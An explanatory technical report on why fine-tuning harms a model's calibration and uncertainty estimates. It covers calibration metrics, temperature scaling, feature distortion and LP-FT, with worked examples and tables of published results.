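# Why fine-tuning damages a model's uncertainty estimates and how to prevent it

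## What uncertainty estimates are and what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning, also called specializing, means training a pretrained model further on a narrower task or body of data. For example, it can turn a general image model into a bird classifier, or a general language model into a company's help desk. Fine-tuning usually helps the model get more of the task's questions right. Before fine-tuning, the probability a model gives an answer is often close to the chance that the answer is right, but ordinary training for a task does nothing in particular to preserve this. The fine-tuned model may then give wrong answers with high probability, or answer questions it used to decline.

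*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the second failure. The researchers asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended before that date. The model replied that it had no information about such an announcement and asked for more context. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on invented facts unrelated to the question. A copy with all its weights retrained answered that it was a 14-year-old boy, and a copy trained with LoRA, a lighter method, named Ringo Starr. Both copies had lost the original model's tendency to decline when it lacked the information.

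### Confidence, calibration, discrimination and abstention

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. In an image classifier, it is the largest of the class probabilities. The last layer, called the head, produces one score (a logit) for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In a language model, confidence can be measured in at least three ways, which can give different results.

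The most direct uncertainty estimate comes from the model's token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens already written. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer, but badly for open-ended ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens, so the probability of the answer is spread over many strings.

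Repeated sampling avoids this problem. It involves asking the model the same question, say, fifty times, grouping the replies by meaning and using the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that this method fails to catch consistent errors. A popular misconception that appears in all fifty samples gets a confidence of 100%.

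Another way to get an uncertainty estimate is to ask the model how confident it is, and it might write "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and that chatbot users see only the words. A finding about one of these measures is weak evidence about the others.

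Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of answers drawn from some source, not of a single answer. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when the model lacks the knowledge.

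A model can have any of these without the rest. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Someone who is 99% sure when right and 95% sure when wrong has perfect discrimination and poor calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model that always abstains, by outputting "I don't know", makes no errors, though it would be useless. A well-calibrated model can still make things up, giving false answers at suitably low probabilities. The paper proves a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

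### Two scores, worked on ten predictions

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* answers into *M* groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

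$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose three models give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in their confidence. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Outcome | Model A | A's squared error | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
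| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | right | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **ECE** | | 0.15 | | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| **Brier** | | 0.225 | | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

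Model A gives five answers with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6. Four of the first five are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. Two of the second five are right, so the gap is 0.2. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The squared errors add up to 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

Model B, like the rain forecaster, always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, so its ECE is perfect but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that always returning the average is a trivial way to get an ideal ECE. A's Brier score is slightly better than B's, and the score's standard decomposition shows why. The score equals uncertainty (how mixed the outcomes are) minus resolution (how far accuracy differs between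 confidence levels) plus reliability (the squared calibration gap). For A that is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.225, and for B it is 0.24 − 0 + 0 = 0.24. Model C has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, yet its confidence separates all its errors from its correct answers. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a training method has preserved useful confidence estimates, and a model with a high ECE may need only to have its confidence rescaled.

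### Why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities

Language models learn in pretraining by minimizing log loss, also called cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context the next word is "rain" 70% of the time. A model that gives "rain" probability *p* has an expected loss of

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

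Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = 0.7, where the loss is 0.611. The loss rises to 0.765 at 0.9 and to 0.693 at 0.5. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is also proper. Accuracy isn't, since 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same guess. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) states the standard general result that only the true conditional distribution minimizes expected log loss.

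No real model reaches that minimum, but calibration requires much less. Kalai and colleagues consider the set of all outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. They define δ as the difference between the total probability the model puts on that set and the share of real text that falls in it. If the probability of everything in the set is multiplied by a factor *s* and the distribution is renormalized, the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 has magnitude δ. So if δ isn't zero, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, and a training process that can make such a crude adjustment should already have made it. This result covers a single threshold, which is weaker than a low ECE, but it explains how a very imperfect model can still be well calibrated.

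The argument concerns expected loss on fresh data, but training minimizes loss on the examples at hand, and this difference matters a good deal for fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence. When they trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, log loss on test images got worse late in training while test error still fell from 29% to 27%, which means the network's probabilities got worse even as its classifications improved. This is much more likely when fine-tuning makes several passes over a few thousand labeled examples than during pretraining on a vast corpus.

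### Calibration of whole answers

A model may assign accurate probabilities to each next token and still be wrong about how often its final answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of when calibration on tokens carries over to answers, using the repeated-sampling measure of confidence.

Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its log loss by assigning slightly less probability to every phrasing of the majority answer on such questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated about its answers exactly when no such improvement is possible. They then assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds every improvement that is *easy to learn*. To make this one, the model has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, so it must already represent,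 in some usable form, how its answers will be distributed. That is plausible for a question like the capital of France, but less so for a maths problem that the model works out in steps, because the final answer isn't settled until the end.

Their experiments are consistent with this. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those under a billion parameters. With step-by-step reasoning, the same models were poorly calibrated on the maths sets because they were underconfident. The most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right but appeared in far fewer than all of the samples. In a more direct test, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well,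 calibration error was low.

The theory's guarantee also covers supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss too, but not the reward-based methods that turn models into assistants. Log loss itself is therefore not the cause of the damage. When supervised fine-tuning harms a model's uncertainty estimates, the likely causes are overfitting to a small dataset and inputs that the dataset doesn't represent.

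### What fine-tuning trains, and on what

The layers before a network's head compute features, the internal representation of an input, and the head maps those features to logits. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights in both parts, usually with a new head for the new task. A linear probe trains only the head, so the features of every input stay as pretraining left them.

LoRA lies in between. It freezes each original weight matrix *W*, trains only two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and adds their product *BA* to *W*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers. The low rank limits the kinds of change training can make, but the change can still be large, as the Ringo Starr answer suggests.

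In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution inputs come from a different one. For a classifier fine-tuned on photographs of 200 bird species, new photographs from the same collection are in-distribution. Blurred photographs or drawings of those species are out-of-distribution, though each still has a right label. A picture of a truck is also out-of-distribution, but it has no right label, so the best the classifier can do is report low confidence. This report defines both terms relative to the fine-tuning data. An input can be far from that data but common in the pretraining data, and fine-tuning can then erase some of what the model had learned about such inputs.

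Fine-tuning does not always damage a model's uncertainty estimates. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports on 216 combinations of task, model and confidence measure in translation, question answering and mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence was worse at separating good outputs from bad in 112 combinations and better in 104; 43 of the declines and 47 of the gains were statistically significant. The paper calls this calibration, but it measures only ranking, which this report calls discrimination. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it denied this with a confidence of 0.70. Fine-tuning is still a risk because nothing about the model beforehand showed whether a given combination would improve or decline.

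### Temperature scaling, and the case for prevention

The standard repair leaves the trained model alone. Temperature scaling divides all its logits by one constant *T* before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \ \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top answer has a confidence of 87%. Dividing them by *T* = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 67%. The order of the answers doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. The only parameter to fit is *T*, which is chosen to minimize log loss on held-out labeled data. This takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues tested the method on several networks, including an ImageNet-pretrained one that they had fine-tuned on those 200 bird species. Its ECE fell from 9.19% to 1.85%.

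They also assumed that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. Suppose the model above is right 67% of the time on familiar inputs when its logits are 4, 2 and 0. Then *T* = 2 makes its confidence match its accuracy. If unfamiliar inputs produce the same logits but the model is right on only 40% of them, the adjusted confidence is 27 points too high. A temperature of about 10 would fix that but leave the familiar answers 27 points underconfident, so no single temperature works for both kinds of input.

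In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues measured how well temperature scaling works under shift, using image networks trained from scratch and 80 distortions of the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100, it cut the median ECE across distortions from 0.127 to 0.049 and the upper quartile from 0.288 to 0.180. On an advertising dataset, it made the median slightly worse. Temperature scaling therefore usually helps under shift, but it removes a smaller share of the error for the distortions that hurt calibration most.

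Language models show a similar pattern. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers, fitting the temperature on one task and applying it to another. Average ECE fell from 0.393 to 0.281, but the Brier score got worse in 13% of the 448 transfers. (Each transfer had only 24 test items, so only the averages are informative.) AUROC stayed at 0.611 because, when each answer has a single probability, dividing the logits by a positive constant cannot change the answers' ranking. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) also states that temperature scaling "cannot create discriminative signal where none exists."

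Afrin and Shihab prove that no repair method can guarantee better results without labels from the new source. Suppose two cases have identical unlabeled inputs and scores, but the answers are right a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. Any method must return the same estimate for both, so it is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. This limit also applies to preventive training, but preventive training can draw on the pretrained model, which has learned from far more data than the fine-tuning set and may still handle unfamiliar inputs sensibly if training leaves that ability intact.

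Fine-tuning sometimes leaves little of a model's uncertainty estimates to repair. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) fine-tuned a text classifier and then tested it on text unrelated to its task. Its average confidence on that text rose to nearly 100%, higher than on the task itself. A temperature high enough to bring this down would also reduce its confidence in correct answers.

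Prevention means choosing which weights to train, how far to let them move, what data to include and which loss to minimize so that fine-tuning doesn't damage the uncertainty estimates in the first place. It may help, since *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) cites several experiments in which changes to training, such as data augmentation, beat temperature scaling alone. But prevention can lower accuracy on the new task, whereas fitting a temperature leaves accuracy unchanged and takes little compute. A fair test of a preventive method therefore compares it with plain fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling.

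## Full fine-tuning against a linear probe on ten distribution shifts

A linear probe is the most cautious way to specialize a pretrained model, because it trains only a linear head and leaves the features unchanged. Researchers had mostly used probes to study what a model's features contain. When they wanted accuracy, they fine-tuned all the weights, which usually gives better results on test data that resemble the training data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that the probe is often more accurate on unfamiliar inputs. They traced this to feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but leaves those of other inputs almost unchanged, so the same head no longer works well for both.

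### Six training sets and ten tests

Kumar and colleagues adapted pretrained image models to six datasets and tested them on ten outside datasets with the same labels. For CIFAR-10, Entity-30 and Living-17, they started from MoCo-v2, a network trained on unlabeled ImageNet photographs, and for the satellite dataset FMoW, from a similar network trained on unlabeled satellite images. For DomainNet and ImageNet, they used versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of captioned web images. They chose the learning rate and stopping point using in-distribution data and used the outside data only for the final measurement.

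| Training data | Outside test data | Full fine-tuning (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, photographs from another collection | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Entity-30, broad classes such as "fruit" | Other subtypes of each class | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17, animals (black and sloth bears) | Other subtypes (brown and polar bears) | 77.8 | 82.2 |
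| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close replica | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| **Average** | | **59.3** | **66.2** |

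In-distribution, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and the probe 82.9%. On out-of-distribution data, the probe was more accurate on eight of the ten tests, all but the two replicas. It led by 18 to 24 points on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, all tested with CLIP models, but by only about one point on average over the other seven tests. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain the pattern, since the training sets ranged from about 20,000 examples to over a million. It may explain why the probe was also more accurate in-distribution on DomainNet, one of the smallest sets, by 89.4% to 84.5%.

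### Why one head stops fitting

The theory uses about the simplest model that has both features and a head. An input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, a matrix *B* turns it into *k* features, and the head *v* turns those into a prediction, *v*ᵀ*Bx*. Let the rows of *X* be the training inputs and let *Y* hold the right answers. The loss is the squared error, ‖*XB*ᵀ*v* − *Y*‖², and its gradient with respect to *B* is

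$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Because of the *X* at the end, every update to *B* is a weighted sum of terms *vx*ᵀ, where *x* is a training input. If a direction *u* is perpendicular to all the training inputs, each *x*ᵀ*u* is zero, so no update changes *Bu*, and the features for that direction keep their pretrained values. But training also adjusts the head *v* to suit the changed features of the training inputs, and the same *v* then multiplies the unchanged features for directions like *u*.

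A two-dimensional example shows the damage. Suppose the model has a single feature, with weights (0.6, 0.8) on the two input coordinates. The true weights are (1.2, 1.6), twice the feature's weights, so pretraining has found the right feature and only the head remains to be learned. All the training inputs lie on the first axis, so we can use one of them, (1, 0), to represent the rest. Its correct output is 1.2.

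A linear probe solves 0.6*v* = 1.2, so it learns a head of 2. At (0, 1), which is very unlike the training data, it predicts 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. This prediction is correct, as are its predictions for all other inputs.

Fine-tuning from a head of 0 changes two numbers, the head *v* and the first feature weight *b*, which starts at 0.6. The second weight stays at 0.8 because no training input has a second coordinate. With very small steps, the two numbers change at rates

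$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2b\,(1.2 - vb), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2v\,(1.2 - vb)$$

Multiplying the first rate by *v* and the second by *b* gives the same quantity, so *b*² − *v*² stays at its starting value of 0.36. Training stops when *vb* = 1.2. The only positive solution to both equations is *b* ≈ 1.180 and *v* ≈ 1.017. The features are now about (1.18, 0.8), and at (0, 1) the model predicts 0.8 × 1.017 ≈ 0.81, about half the right answer.

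The same calculation works for any starting head:

| Starting head | Final features | Final head | Prediction at (1, 0), truth 1.2 | Prediction at (0, 1), truth 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.18, 0.8) | 1.02 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.8) | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 (the probe's head) | (0.60, 0.8) | 2.00 | 1.2 | 1.60 |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.8) | 2.97 | 1.2 | 2.37 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly, so neither the training loss nor a test on similar data could distinguish them. When fine-tuning starts from the probe's head, the error is already zero, so both gradients are zero and the model doesn't change.

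Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for models with many features. At every moment of fine-tuning, the out-of-distribution error has a lower bound:

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here *w*⋆ is the vector of true weights, and σ_min(Σ) measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The value of cos θ is larger when the original features rely more on directions absent from the training data. The term φ depends on the distance between the starting head and the ideal one, and ε is the error in the original features. The proof uses the coupling between head and features shown in the example. To be right on inputs outside the training data, the head must move close to its ideal value, but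 moving it far also changes the features of the training inputs. Either way, the model gets some inputs wrong. If ε is large, the bound is negative and therefore trivial, so the theorem is informative only when the original features are good.

When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning can, under mild conditions, fit in-distribution data exactly by altering them, which a probe can't do. This accounts for fine-tuning's in-distribution advantage in the measured averages.

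### Starting from the probe's head

The example suggests LP-FT, which trains a linear probe first and then fine-tunes all the weights from there. Some practitioners already used it as a rule of thumb, though not to improve accuracy under shift. The first step takes little compute because the probe is quick to train, and in the ImageNet runs Kumar and colleagues gave both methods the same compute.

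LP-FT averaged 85.7% in-distribution, about 1 point above full fine-tuning, and 68.9% out-of-distribution, about 10 points above it. It also beat the linear probe on both averages. LP-FT had the best in-distribution score on every dataset except FMoW, where it reached 51.8% and full fine-tuning reached 56.5%. A better fit to the task doesn't fully explain the gain under shift. At training checkpoints where both methods scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

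The theory also suggests other remedies, such as letting the head learn faster than the features or penalizing movement away from the original weights. In the two-dimensional example, a learning rate ten times higher for the head gives a prediction of 1.24 at (0, 1), which is better than 0.81 but still short of 1.6. The comparison on Living-17 came out similarly:

| Method on Living-17 | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) |
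|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| Tenfold learning rate for the head | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Side-tuning (frozen network plus a new trainable one) | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| Linear probe | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

With CLIP models on the same dataset, LP-FT performed slightly worse than the probe out-of-distribution, but it closed 75% to 86% of the gap between full fine-tuning and the probe.

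### Did the features move as the theory predicts?

Stopping earlier to avoid overfitting would not close full fine-tuning's gap with the probe. When Kumar and colleagues chose each method's settings using the outside data itself, an advantage no one has in practice, full fine-tuning rose to 61.3% and the probe to 67.1%. The better method changed only on FMoW. Stopping earlier doesn't help in the two-dimensional example either. As the head grows from 0 to 1.02, the prediction at (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.81 and never comes close to 1.6.

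The paper also reports how far each picture's features moved during training. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved them an average of 0.0188 for in-distribution pictures and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution ones, while LP-FT moved them only 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five datasets and both methods, in-distribution features moved further in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was full fine-tuning on FMoW.

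Features of the unfamiliar Living-17 animals moved less than those of the familiar ones, as predicted, but they still moved 89% as far. The linear model allows for this, since it leaves features unchanged only for inputs perpendicular to the training data. In the example, the feature of the input (1, 1) goes from 1.4 to 1.98. A polar bear looks much like a black bear, so its features will move too. Still, an 11% difference in movement doesn't easily explain a loss of several points of accuracy. The success of LP-FT is better evidence, because changing only the starting head reduced both the movement and the loss of accuracy.

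Later measurements give mixed support to the feature-distortion explanation. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) examined models that many clients train jointly and then adapt to their own data. On DomainNet, greater feature distortion accompanied larger drops in performance on other clients' data, and LP-FT beat full fine-tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found that, across 18 language models and 17 tasks, full fine-tuning moved the features of every input in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.90 to a shared component. A shift that uniform would probably move the features of unfamiliar inputs too. If so, feature distortion in language models would have to come from the smaller part of the change that differs between inputs, rather than from unfamiliar inputs' features staying where they were.

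Robotics provides a more direct test of the claim that an untrained head does the harm. Engineers often attach a new module to a pretrained vision-language model and train the two together. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that gradients from a new, randomly initialized module can harm the original network's training, and recommends blocking them. In *Wiring Matters* (2026), a robot model scored 96.2% on a set of manipulation tasks with the new head's gradient blocked and 85.5% without the block, which was 7.6 points below the same model with no extra head. Without the block, the model could still recognize and reach objects, but it had become worse at following instructions, an ability it owed to pretraining. Blocking can also keep the original network from learning new features it needs. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) found no consistent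 benefit from blocking in driving models, and predictions of the car's path got much worse if the original network had no other training signal for actions.

### Good features and a large shift

The theory predicts an advantage for the probe only if the original features are good and the test data are far from the training data. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when each condition fails. With MoCo-v1, an older network that is 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning beat the probe on Living-17 both in-distribution (96% to 92%) and out-of-distribution (71% to 66%). On CIFAR-10.1, which barely differs from CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat the probe by almost 10 points, though LP-FT did best, at 93.5%.

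The condition on features explains much of the disagreement among later results. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) found that fine-tuning vision-language models on ImageNet raised in-distribution accuracy but substantially lowered out-of-distribution accuracy for every architecture tested. On specialized data that the original models handled badly, fine-tuning often raised both, in-distribution accuracy by more than 25 points and out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 20. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that linear probes preserved robustness best for CLIP and models with similarly large pretraining sets, but other methods did better for models pretrained on ImageNet. This fits the large gaps for CLIP in the table of ten tests.

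Medical models provide examples of both outcomes. For one pathology model, full fine-tuning and a probe did about equally well on local data, but the probe did better on patients from elsewhere, according to the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). But in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), fine-tuning made models more robust. The original features of one of them, Phikon-v2, grouped tissue images by hospital and hardly at all by disease, a problem that would have remained if fine-tuning had preserved similar features. After fine-tuning, the features grouped the images by disease.

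Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*, found both situations among five models of brain recordings. A probe on the frozen features of one model, BENDR, did no better than chance on the four-class tasks, so BENDR was usable only after fine-tuning. In other cases the probe did well and the fine-tuned model did not. The researchers think this is consistent with feature distortion on small datasets. They used the same fine-tuning learning rate for every model, so better tuning might have avoided some of the losses.

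A linear probe is a reasonable way to test, before fine-tuning, whether a model's features are good enough. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught language models arbitrary new labels based on facts they already knew. For example, a model might learn that the emblem of Paris is a crab, where "crab" stands for Europe, though the model isn't told this, and then be asked for the emblem of Munich. Across 70 such relations and eleven models, the accuracy of a linear probe on the original features predicted success after full fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. Whether the model could recall the original fact was a weaker predictor. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found the same relationship in small models that differed only in their pretraining random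 seed. Neither paper compared fine-tuning with leaving the features frozen, so a good probe score indicates that the features are worth preserving but doesn't settle which method to use.

### Where LP-FT falls short

Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT avoids distortion only for perfect features, where the probe alone would have been enough, and they called this a first-cut result. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) covers a harder case, in which the new task needs a feature the model lacks. In the paper's simulation, the network already had 20 of the 21 features it needed. A probe can't supply the missing one, so it compensates by giving the other 20 the wrong weights. Once full fine-tuning begins, the network learns the missing feature, and the old features shift as it corrects those weights.

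LP-FT therefore did well for the first few epochs and then deteriorated, and by the end it had distorted the old features about as much as plain fine-tuning. Training the inner layers much more slowly than the head, or penalizing movement of the inner weights, kept those features nearly intact and reached a lower test error, but took more epochs. On Living-17 the ranking was reversed. One reason may be that a network pretrained on ImageNet already had most of the features needed to tell animals apart. Another may be that the tenfold difference in learning rates was small compared with the extreme ratio the theory assumes.

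The new head's initial size also matters. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, point out that earlier theories of this kind mostly concern linear networks in which learning doesn't depend on how much the features change. In their model it does, and a large initial head keeps fine-tuning from using what the network learned in pretraining. They pretrained an image network on 98 of CIFAR-100's classes and fine-tuned it on the other two. Shrinking the head before fine-tuning improved accuracy at intermediate training-set sizes, but the test used familiar classes and did not involve distribution shift.

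Fine-tuning can also do harm when the training set is very small. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that with little target data, even LP-FT often made vision transformers notably worse. *FACT* (2026), which studies how to choose a few examples to label, recommends the plain probe in most such cases, but notes that the linear analysis behind this advice is a simplification.

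### Accuracy and confidence

Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, and their theory doesn't determine whether fine-tuning would raise or lower confidence. If the predictions in the two-dimensional example were logits for a yes-or-no question, the correct value at (0, 1), 1.6, would correspond to a confidence of 83%. Fine-tuning from a head of 0 would give 69%, and fine-tuning from a head of 3 would give 91%, so the same kind of distortion can make a model underconfident or overconfident.

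## The same training methods scored on calibration

LP-FT protects a model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data by limiting how much training changes its features. If feature distortion were also the main cause of bad confidence estimates, LP-FT should protect those too. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested this in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, using three of Kumar and colleagues' tasks and the same kinds of pretrained model. No method had the best calibration on all three tasks, and LP-FT never had the best on out-of-distribution data.

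### Three tasks and three methods

To score calibration, Trivedi and colleagues used the root-mean-square (RMS) error

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathrm{acc}(c) - c)^2\right]}$$

where acc(*c*) is the accuracy of answers given with confidence *c*. Because it squares the gaps, large ones count for more than they do in ECE. The researchers also measured how well each model separated its normal test pictures from anomalies that have no right label, such as random noise, textures and house numbers. The last column below shows how similar the features of familiar pictures were before and after training, where 1 means unchanged.

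| Task and method | Accuracy in-distribution (%) | Accuracy out-of-distribution (%) | RMS error in-distribution (points) | RMS error out-of-distribution (points) | Anomaly AUROC | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| Linear probe | 91.4 | 81.9 | 4.1 | 13.0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.4 | 87.5 | 3.3 | **7.7** | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LP-FT | 94.4 | 86.8 | 4.8 | 11.4 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
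| **Living-17** | | | | | | |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 81.2 | 6.9 | 8.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.2 | 71.7 | 11.3 | **7.1** | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| LP-FT | 96.4 | 82.6 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **DomainNet** | | | | | | |
| Linear probe | 89.1 | 80.1 | 3.6 | **9.9** | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1 | 45.2 | 16.3 | 44.0 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| LP-FT | 89.9 | 79.9 | 4.3 | 19.8 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

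(The paper's main table gives smaller out-of-distribution errors for DomainNet, but they match the appendix's figures for artificially corrupted sketches. The errors above are the appendix's own out-of-distribution figures. Full fine-tuning is far worst in both versions.)

Full fine-tuning had the lowest out-of-distribution calibration error on CIFAR-10 and Living-17, but on DomainNet its error was more than four times the probe's. Trivedi and colleagues ranked the methods within each task and averaged the ranks, which puts full fine-tuning first. Averaging the errors instead puts it last, at 19.6 points, behind LP-FT at 14.6 and the probe at 10.6. The average error is the better guide for someone who can't tell in advance whether a new task will resemble DomainNet.

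Living-17 is the hardest result to explain with the feature-distortion theory. LP-FT barely changed the features and had the best accuracy on both kinds of data, but it had the worst out-of-distribution calibration. Full fine-tuning had the best calibration, even though it changed the features much more and was almost 10 points less accurate than the probe.

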